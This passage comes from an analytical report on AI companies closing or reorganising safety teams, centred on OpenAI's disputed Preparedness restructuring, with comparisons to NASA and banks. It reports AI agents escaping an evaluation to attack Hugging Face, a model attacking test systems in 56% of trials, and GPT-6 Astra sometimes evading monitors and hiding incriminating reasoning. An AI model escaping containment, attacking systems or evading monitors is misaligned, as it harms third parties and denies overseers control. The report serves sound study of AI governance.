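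The break-in shows that these precautions failed, but it reveals much less about the Preparedness team. Designing cyber tests was part of the team's original job, so its members may have helped create the evaluation from which the agents escaped. However, OpenAI's announcements about the incident do not identify who ran the evaluation or who was responsible for isolating the agents. In 2023 OpenAI had given responsibility for the security of its models and networks to a separate Security team.

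### What the two sides accept and contest

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. Different people took charge of biological and cyber risks. The Next Web, which based an article on that report, found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

OpenAI responded on 18 August, when a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

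Both sides accept that the work continues and that OpenAI has divided it by subject among senior people, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. In its statement, OpenAI did not say how many members the team has, whether they share a budget, or who has led it since Scandinaro changed jobs. Jain may now lead it directly as part of a larger job. OpenAI also did not name the three research leaders. Scandinaro could be one of them, since he works on self-improving AI.

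OpenAI's explanations add to the confusion about whether it split up the team. Greg Brockman, its president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That sounds more like a reason for the split than a denial of it, but Brockman may have been talking about the wider merger of safety and research, which OpenAI doesn't dispute.

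The evidence favours the Financial Times on whether Preparedness was still a central team with its own leader. The team's head moved to another job after five months, and when asked about the team, OpenAI described three specialists and their shared manager. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the newspaper relied on people inside the company whom outsiders cannot question. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the names of the team's members and leader.

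OpenAI's denial does correct The Next Web's claim that decisions about catastrophic risk now sat with people "inside the teams shipping the product". If the research leaders report to Jain, their manager is responsible for safety, not for a product. But the July merger may have placed Jain under an executive responsible for both safety and research progress.

Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader, repeated his 2024 criticism of OpenAI's priorities to the Financial Times, but he had left long before this reorganisation. A source told the newspaper of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among current staff that the company was not focused enough.

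### The August slowdown

A week after the reported end of the team, OpenAI slowed work on its next major model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

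On 18 August, the day it denied disbanding the team, OpenAI also disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

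The attack nevertheless led to some of the restrictions. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week training pause also followed the attack. Only the special restrictions on Astra came from the test results of early August.

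The new monitoring system partly shows who can stop a model in an emergency. If it detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. These checks add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work they cover.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models. The framework required the company to halt work until it had specified good enough safeguards, but OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. That fits the rule if the controls met the Critical standard, but outsiders can't check because the 2025 framework detailed security requirements only for High models. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI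 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still planning the revision after it had identified Astra as possibly Critical.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after a short delay. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In one assessment, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

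OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for the safeguards. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

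OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's new precautions rely partly on reading that reasoning.

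### Why the order of events does not show cause

The dates do not establish that any of these events led to the next, though they can easily look like a single story in which agents escape, the company closes the team that should have foreseen it, and a dangerous model then forces the company to slow down.

OpenAI may have decided to reorganise the Preparedness team before it knew about the attack. It was already merging safety with research by 11 July, and CTech reports that the team ended only days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack, which is usually too little time to plan changes to several people's jobs. The attack may also have hastened the decision, for instance because managers wanted cyber specialists to work more closely with the people who ran the research systems. Without records showing who decided and when, both accounts are guesses.

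There is also no good evidence that ending the team made the attack more likely, since the attack came first. Scandinaro had been in charge for about five months by then, and OpenAI had said as early as April 2025 that preparedness work was spread among several teams. A critic who argues that this earlier dispersal weakened the company's defences would have to show that a stronger central team would have found the agents' message board.

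The slowdown in August is better evidence of OpenAI's remaining ability to detect catastrophic risks. OpenAI ran the decisive tests on Astra in the first week of August, after the Preparedness team had reportedly ended. The company could still run and interpret the tests, and it acted on the result even though this delayed an important product. This is evidence that it had not lost that ability. However, the testers were probably using methods and expertise that the Preparedness team had built up over nearly three years, so the episode does not show that the new arrangement works better than the old one.

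OpenAI started restricting its research systems right after the attack in July, although The Next Web wrote that restraint "arrived in August", after the team had gone. The Next Web also suggested that a named team had "owned that call" under the old structure, but this overstates the team's authority, because even in 2023 the decision belonged to the chief executive.

### Who decides now

Under the 2025 framework, Sam Altman or someone he designates still makes the final decision. He or his designee also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. Agarwal had led the group for two months by April 2025, so her first term would have ended in early 2026. The framework does not name the members. Altman no longer sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired since September 2024.

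OpenAI has not shown how this worked in the Astra case. In its announcements between 7 August and 3 September, it wrote that "we" had reached each conclusion. It did not say in them what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, whether Altman made the decision himself, or what the board committee did.

OpenAI's organisation became harder to follow in May 2026, when the company published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for handling the most serious risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the head of safety systems is one of the executives who can propose changes to the governance framework. Heidecke,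 who held that post, was leaving about six weeks later.

OpenAI did not list the promised revision of the Preparedness Framework among the announcements on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November. The list does include Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

OpenAI has also started to let outsiders examine its work more closely. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It resembles part of Brundage's auditing proposal, but he also wants auditors to examine how a company's leaders make decisions, which the subjects OpenAI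 listed do not clearly include.

California sued OpenAI the same day, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation concerns OpenAI's precautions before the attack, so a court could rule for either side without deciding whether the Preparedness team still exists. But the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show who ran the cyber tests, who was responsible for containing the agents, and when OpenAI decided to reorganise the team.

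## What triggered the dissolutions: the cases compared

Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI ended nine safety or ethics teams between December 2020 and July 2026, counting OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company says still exists. The table leaves out Twitter's ethics team, which a new owner closed in 2022, and Google DeepMind's responsibility team, which Google moved to another division in 2026 without breaking it up.

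| Team and date | Size and work | What came before | Company's reason | Staff | Named successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI, December 2020 to February 2021 | About 12; research | Dispute over a paper on language models | Said one leader resigned and the other broke security rules | Both leaders out; the rest merged into a larger group | Marian Croak's responsible AI centre |
| Meta Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | About 24; product advice | First fall in revenue as a public company | None specific; said it kept the team's goals | Most due to move, with no guarantee of a job | None |
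| Microsoft ethics and society, October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30, then 7; product design | Push to release OpenAI's models; company-wide layoffs | Work belongs throughout the company | Most moved; 7 laid off | None, but the Office of Responsible AI continued |
| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Not published; fairness and privacy | New generative AI group | To "scale to meet our future needs" | Moved to generative AI and infrastructure | None |
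| Google Responsible Innovation, January 2024 | About 30; reviews | Leader left the post | To put the work at the centre of trust and safety | About 90% moved to trust and safety | Trust and safety |
| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | About 25; alignment research | Both leaders resigned | Wanted testing and research closely linked | Moved within research | Alignment research under John Schulman |
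| OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Not published; policy advice | Leader resigned | None | Spread among other teams | Mission Alignment, for some projects |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, by February 2026 | 7; company mission and policy | No known event | Routine reorganisation | Moved to other teams | None at the time |
| OpenAI Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Not published; catastrophic risk tests | Safety merged with research; attack on Hugging Face | Denies closing it | Work divided by subject | OpenAI says the team continues |

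In every case the company kept most of the staff or said it expected to. Five of the nine teams had just lost their leader or were about to. OpenAI ran four of the nine, so a pattern in the table may reflect OpenAI's practices more than the industry's.

### Five explanations

The explanation that companies were rushing to release products fits Microsoft's case better than the others. In a leaked recording, a vice-president said the company was moving most of its ethics and society team because executives wanted to release OpenAI's models quickly. OpenAI's breakup of its Mission Alignment team is evidence against this explanation. The team's seven members worked on OpenAI's purpose and long-term policy questions, and they were not known to be holding up a launch.

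Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. If he is right, competition helps to explain why safety teams are weak across the industry. It explains much less about why a particular company closed a particular team, since companies that kept their teams faced it too.

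Cost-cutting is a plausible explanation for the closure of Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which came two months after the company reported falling revenue and its chief executive called for smaller teams. The best counterexample is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI was growing fast when it dissolved the team in May 2024, and it reassigned the remaining staff, so it saved little or nothing on salaries. However, executives who refused the team's requests for chips were saving computing power, which was scarcer than staff. OpenAI had earlier promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at that point to the problem the team worked on.

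OpenAI was also trying to narrow its activities when the Preparedness team reportedly ended. According to The Next Web, Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the main ChatGPT business, and the company closed its video app, Sora. It was also preparing to go public. This suggests that OpenAI more likely ended the team to look simpler to investors than to save money, since nobody on the team appears to have lost their job.

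Conflict over unwelcome findings explains what happened to Google's Ethical AI team better than it explains any other case. Google ordered one of the team's two leaders to retract a paper or remove her colleagues' names from it, and within three months both leaders were gone. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had an inconvenient finding, but it published it. Its best-known paper concluded that the usual way of training chatbots would probably work badly on superhuman models. The team's known dispute with executives was over compute and priorities.

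Secrecy makes such conflicts hard to rule out in other cases, because a team that closed after a private dispute could look the same from outside as one that closed in a routine reorganisation. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their study of ethics workers, and many declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Until May 2024, OpenAI's separation agreements also gave former staff a financial reason to keep quiet.

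OpenAI's AGI Readiness team is the strongest example of a dissolution triggered by the loss of a leader. OpenAI broke up the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and gave no other explanation. But three months earlier, the company had moved Aleksander Mądry out of the Preparedness team and appointed a new leader. It could have done the same for AGI Readiness. A resignation gives managers a convenient time to close a team, but they still have to decide not to replace the leader.

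A team's weakness can also contribute to its leader's departure. Jan Leike resigned from Superalignment after months of disagreement over priorities and difficulty getting compute, so the team was already weak when he left, and his departure should not be counted as the cause of its closure.

Google's breakup of its Responsible Innovation team comes closest to a carefully planned redesign. Google had started to build its reviews into a wider system for managing risk before it split the team. It then moved nearly all the staff to one established department and gave a reason, but declined to explain how the reviews would work afterwards. Microsoft's decision to eliminate its ethics and society team seems less carefully planned, because it had told members five months earlier that the team was not going away.

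Several of these explanations can apply to the same team. A change in priorities had weakened both Microsoft's team and the Superalignment team months before a layoff or a resignation determined when each one ended. News reports concentrate on that last event, which may have mattered least. But outsiders know about the earlier decline only because someone leaked a recording or insiders talked to a reporter. No comparable evidence shows what managers were saying in the months before Mission Alignment and the two Meta teams were dissolved.

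### Why such teams are fragile

Research on ethics workers helps explain why a change in priorities can do so much damage. Ali and colleagues interpret the problem as decoupling, which in the study of organisations means a gap between formal policy, daily practice and results.

The idea of decoupling comes from research on how organisations respond to outside pressure. Schools are a standard example. A head teacher may announce a programme to improve lessons but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The announcement satisfies parents and officials even if teaching stays the same. In a less obvious form of decoupling, people follow the policy, but it has little effect on the outcome it was supposed to improve. For instance, a technology company might review every product for fairness and release the products unchanged.

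Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second kind of gap because its results are hard to measure and its goals come from outside the company's main business. They found three obstacles in practice.

Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before its release, when any serious recommendation meant a delay. Several people said reviews worked better at the design stage, and a few were at companies that required an assessment at the start of a project.

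Companies also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics work seldom produced numbers to weigh against them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone find it, so the company kept to its existing targets. Similarly, engineers who tried fairness software asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%, but often the law did not specify one and the ethics staff could not tell them.

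Constant reorganisation was the third obstacle, because ethics workers depended on knowing their colleagues. One person in trust and safety would find out who had influence in a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Such knowledge takes months to build and disappears when either side gets a new manager.

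These findings may explain why the dissolutions so often involved the loss of a leader. A team with no formal power to change a product relies on its leader to persuade others, and it loses that influence when the leader leaves. Ali and colleagues also expect decoupled organisations to go through repeated waves of reform. OpenAI's record looks rather like this, since it set up Mission Alignment shortly before AGI Readiness ended and later gave related work to Strategic Futures.

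The study has important limits. Four of its 25 interviews were with people who worked in machine learning but not on responsible AI, and one researcher conducted all 25. The companies are anonymous, so readers can't check an account against what happened to a particular team. One of the study's four authors worked at Google Research. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, while those who feared for their jobs may have refused, and readers can't know which effect was larger.

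Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew personally whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. That is far too few replies to generalise from, but they suggest that some ethics staff had little contact with the people who controlled launches. The study describes conditions that could weaken any ethics team, but it did not compare teams that closed with teams that lasted, so it cannot show that those conditions caused a closure.

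The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues covers far more people and confirms that responsible AI work has become more professional. In early studies, developers discovered bias by chance or started an informal check after a conversation at the office. In studies from 2023 onwards, some companies had regular procedures for fairness testing, and some employees had to document their models to meet their performance targets. For one of the stronger studies in the review, researchers interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, who thought their industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

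Yet teams remained understaffed. Companies assigned engineers to model development first, and even managers with responsible AI duties often used new posts for product work. Design and policy jobs were particularly insecure. Staff took on work outside their official roles, which many studies linked to burnout.

Both findings can be true because writing a procedure costs less than employing enough people to carry it out. Deng and colleagues compare this with how American companies responded to laws against discrimination. Firms created personnel departments and complaint procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct, sometimes even when the firms had not much changed how they treated people. Responsible AI could follow the same path, with companies publishing more detailed processes while the people running them lose influence.

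The review is limited evidence about these nine cases. It includes only peer-reviewed studies published by August 2025, and 106 of them used interviews. Most examined older kinds of AI that make predictions or classify data, and only nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research on frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because so little exists, so their conclusions may not apply to the four OpenAI teams. Several studies may also have drawn on staff from the same few employers, so the number of papers that mention a problem doesn't show how many companies have it.

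Five of the nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. Employees of Microsoft, which is in the table and had closed its own ethics team, therefore helped judge how far the field had progressed. This doesn't invalidate the findings, which are often unflattering to the industry.

### Teams that did not close

The nine cases are a biased sample because they include only teams that ended. Reporters have very little to write about when a team does the same work for another year, whereas a closure has a date and former members who may want to talk about it. Recent events at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI give some idea of what the sample leaves out.

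Google DeepMind's responsibility team survived a major reorganisation in 2026. Its roughly 90 people kept their task but got new managers in another division. Before the reorganisation, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, gave Google DeepMind a C. The index noted that outsiders could not tell which group at the company could stop a release independently of its executives. A team can therefore survive for years without outsiders knowing whether it has any power.

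Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, and it had a safety team before it had a product. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had grown to more than 5,000 employees by the time it went public in November 2026. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its founding vision and wanted to make AI companies compete on safety.

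People have also left Anthropic over these concerns. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who worked on safeguards resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI within about a week of each other in February 2026. Benton, who left to join the evaluator METR, still described many former colleagues as sincere people frightened by what they were building.

In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him and said the company did not yet have a plan. Other important staff members also endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

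Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had resignations over safety, but it has not announced the closure of any safety team. Such resignations evidently don't always end a team. The outcomes may have differed because Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both leaders in the same week. Anthropic's founders may also value the work more, or its customers and investors may expect it. Two companies are too few for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

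Anthropic's rules did change, however. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. It asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the latest version of its safety policy. A safety team that keeps its name, staff and budget can still lose influence if the company relaxes the rules the team applies, and a list of closures would not show that loss.

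xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, presents the opposite difficulty. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team at all, and lowered its overall grade from D to F. A company without a safety team cannot close one, so xAI would have a perfect record in any count of dissolutions.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, claimed in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). He says he repeatedly complained that xAI was not prioritising safety and warned that Grok could encourage discrimination or spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026). These are one side's claims in a legal dispute. If they are accurate, xAI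 removed a safety advocate by firing one engineer, without any team being reported as dissolved.

### What a fair base rate would require

Researchers can't tell from the nine closures alone whether companies close safety teams unusually often. They would also need to know how many such teams exist and how long they last.

Suppose all the safety teams at the largest AI companies had existed for a combined 150 years. Nine closures would then mean a rate of 6% a year. If the combined total were only 50 years, the rate would be 18%. If these companies closed 10% of their product teams every year, safety teams would be closing less often than product teams in the first case but more often in the second.

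Safety teams may close often simply because AI companies reorganise often, and these companies close product teams as well. OpenAI ended Sora, and SpaceX's AI group, which now develops Grok, laid off about 60 people who had worked on its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. That was most of the team, and far more people than Microsoft laid off from its ethics and society team. Executives also leave often. Twelve had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web.

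Each explanation needs to be checked against safety teams that survived. Five of the nine teams lost their leaders around the time they closed, but this would be much weaker evidence if half of all surviving teams had also lost a leader in a typical year. Researchers would need to record leaders' departures, layoffs, product launches and disputes at surviving teams as carefully as reporters have recorded them at the teams that closed.

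Safety staff are difficult to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published what she called a rough estimate. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, puts the total at about 373 (3.4%) of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had around 200 and xAI two or three. Mentat points out that the estimate does not clearly define safety work.

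Olson's figure for OpenAI is much higher than Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that only about 16 people there were working on AGI safety. If both estimates are reasonable, either OpenAI hired a great many safety staff in the nineteen months between them, or Olson used a broader definition that included many kinds of work Kokotajlo left out. OpenAI closed AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment during the same period, so it may have been adding safety staff while closing teams. A list of dissolutions would not show that hiring.

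Independent counts have had similar problems. One reader objected that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* included Google DeepMind but not the safety staff of other frontier companies. The reader worked at a research institute listed in the analysis as having 25 full-time staff, and thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very powerful AI. If the definition of safety staff can change one institute's total by a factor of four, it could easily reverse a comparison between companies.

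A better study could draw partly on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes a database with staff numbers and a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The advertisements could show when a company started and stopped recruiting for a safety team, but not who left or whether anyone filled the posts.

Companies could supply the rest themselves. The Future of Life Institute's survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five of the nine companies completed it, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those four also received the lowest overall grades. Not answering may have contributed to their grades, but it also means that a study based on voluntary answers would have the least information about the companies that appear to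 do the least on safety.

For a fair study, researchers would have to choose the teams before knowing what became of them. They could list every group with a safety or ethics task at a fixed set of companies on, say, 1 January 2027, and record each group's size, leader, budget and authority over releases. For comparison, they would also list product and research teams of similar size and age. Each year they would check which groups still existed, using a definition of closure set in advance, and record changes of manager and losses of authority separately. Companies would have to give them access to staff records, because public announcements seldom include a team's size and almost never its budget.

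## Whether spreading safety staff across other teams preserves the work

How often companies close safety teams matters less if other teams continue the work. Microsoft said the work would continue when it closed its ethics and society team, and OpenAI has defended its reorganisations in similar terms. There is little direct evidence from AI companies on whether this happens, but banks and NASA have faced the same choice about where to put their risk staff.

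### The case for embedding

A safety specialist on a product team can notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. She knows which data the engineers used, which parts of the system they can change in a day, and whom to ask. A central reviewer may not see the product until it is nearly finished, when the product team may have stopped listening.

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) made this argument in detail in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*. They argued that companies often fail to act on their ethical principles partly because they separate the people who build a system from the people who think about its effects. Ethics staff who have little contact with engineers may not realise what can be changed. They may ban a system that a small alteration would have made acceptable, or approve one whose risks they don't understand. The engineers never hear how ethics staff weigh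 profit against harm, so they don't learn to do it themselves. Schiff and colleagues recommended mixed teams in which philosophers or ethnographers, for example, assess a system's effects while engineers build it.

The paper's argument is plausible, but it is based on a review of earlier work and does not compare companies organised in different ways. The paper also argues for bringing ethics staff closer to engineers, which a company can do without closing its central team.

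### The case against

An embedded safety specialist's career depends on a manager who has a launch date to meet. The manager may sincerely believe that a problem is minor and dismiss the specialist's warnings about it, and nobody else on the team has a reason to disagree.

Embedding also makes it harder for anyone to spot problems that run across the whole company. Ten specialists in ten teams may each find a small fault without learning that all ten faults have the same cause. Schiff and colleagues describe a related "many hands" problem, in which so many people share responsibility for a system's effects that nobody is clearly responsible. Engineers expect managers or lawyers to consider the wider consequences, while managers think their job is to produce good products and revenue.

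Long-term safety research is the hardest work to embed in product teams. A product manager has little reason to fund a study of how to control AI systems that don't exist yet, because it won't improve a product due in a few months. A central team can also struggle to get resources, as Superalignment did with compute, but its leader is responsible for requesting them.

### A six-week delay under each structure

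Suppose a company plans to release a new chatbot on 1 March. On 12 February a tester finds that it refuses to explain how to make a poisonous gas when asked in English, but explains it in 12 of 200 attempts in Swahili. Fixing this requires new training data and another round of tests, which would delay the launch by six weeks.

| Question | The tester is embedded in the chatbot team | The tester belongs to a central safety team |
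|---|---|---|
| Who writes up the result? | The tester, in the team's list of bugs | The tester, in a report to the head of safety |
| Who receives it? | The product manager | The head of safety, who sends it to the executives approving the launch |
| Who can overrule it? | The product manager | An executive senior to both the product manager and the head of safety |
| What record remains? | A bug marked "fix after launch" | The report, a recommendation to delay, and a decision with someone's name on it |

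The product manager may well agree to the delay. But if he decides to launch on time because few customers write in Swahili, nobody above him needs to know there was a decision to make. The tester could report the problem to his superiors, at some risk to her career. In a central team, she can report the result without bypassing her own manager, and an executive who wants to launch anyway has to take responsibility for that decision.

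The central team's advantage is smaller if its report changes on the way up, which was the disputed charge in Google's review of Bard.

The example also understates the value of embedding because it begins in February. An embedded tester might have noticed in November that the safety training contained almost no Swahili and asked a colleague to add some. The fix might have taken three days and delayed nothing. A central tester who first saw the model in February had no chance to do this. Embedding therefore works best for problems that a team can fix early with little work, and worst for unexpected problems that need a lot of work just before launch, when the manager's and tester's interests differ most.

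Suppose another team is building a coding assistant on the same model, and its own tester gets dangerous answers in Korean. With embedded testers, the two problems are recorded as minor bugs on separate lists. A central team would be more likely to realise that the model's safety training doesn't work well outside English, a problem that affects every product built on the model.

### What happened at NASA

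The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

Safety staff at NASA's centres got most of their money from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. The programme "bought" as many safety services from a centre as its budget allowed. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process, so he had to assess his own work independently. The Kennedy Space Center had gone further towards embedding by moving its safety staff into the department that prepared shuttles for flight. The board thought this made them even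 more dependent on the programme and more likely to become too familiar with the people they were checking.

Nobody in the shuttle programme's management was responsible for assessing the risks together. Boeing analysed the dangers to individual parts of the shuttle, but in 2001 the programme stopped requiring it to analyse how those dangers might combine. NASA kept a list of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had granted exceptions to its rules for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those exceptions had gone unreviewed for ten years.

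During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The safety staff at the relevant meetings said very little.

NASA had also lost expertise through a reorganisation. Boeing had just moved the analysis of debris damage from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In October 2002, the shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003. On Columbia's last flight, the Houston engineers did the analysis without help from California for the first time. The piece of foam was 400 times too large for the model they used, which was designed for smaller objects. An AI company that transfers its testers can similarly lose knowledge, even if it cuts no jobs.

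NASA created a central safety office at headquarters after the Challenger disaster of 1986, when a commission called for independent oversight. The office set policy and approved launches, but it didn't control the safety staff at NASA's centres or their budgets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also complained that specialists in the safety of whole systems were too separate from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design. This supports the companies' argument that a detached safety office can be ineffective.

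To combine technical knowledge with independence, the board recommended a new engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only body able to grant exceptions to them, and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted in Warwick's FlightGlobal report on the findings. The authority would get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

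The board had found similar arrangements in organisations with better records. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, the engineers who set the technical requirements were also responsible for safety and did not answer to managers concerned with cost. The programme had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Its director served for at least eight years, while none of the three known leaders of OpenAI's Preparedness team lasted a full year.

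The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checked rockets for the US Air Force. About 2.9% of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. These are raw rates for different rockets and customers, so they can't show how much of the gap was due to the checks.

The investigators knew the outcome, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time. NASA also differed from today's AI companies. Its shuttle budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick, whereas the leading AI companies are growing quickly. The shuttle also had detailed written standards, so an independent authority could decide whether to allow an exception. AI companies have no agreed standard for many of the harms they test for, so an independent reviewer would be in a weaker position. The finding about money applies best to AI companies,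 because people in any industry are reluctant to criticise whoever pays them.

### What happened at banks

Better data are available for banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether banks with powerful risk managers had smaller losses when things went badly. Their sample was 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

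They gave each bank a yearly score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

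They then measured each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the whole period.

Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much banks' scores typically differed) in a bank's score for 2005 and 2006 went with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk here is the average loss on a bad day. These banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase went with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method, which would reduce an average loss of 4.7% to between roughly 4.1% and 4.4%. This difference is modest for one bank on one day, but it recurs on the days when banks are most likely to get into trouble.

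Caution could explain the relationship, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with large losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and affects both its risk-taking and its risk management. To account for this, they compared each bank with itself over time. They also estimated each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, which the bank's own attitude should not affect. The relationship held in both tests. They concluded that caution probably explained some of the relationship but could not explain all of it.

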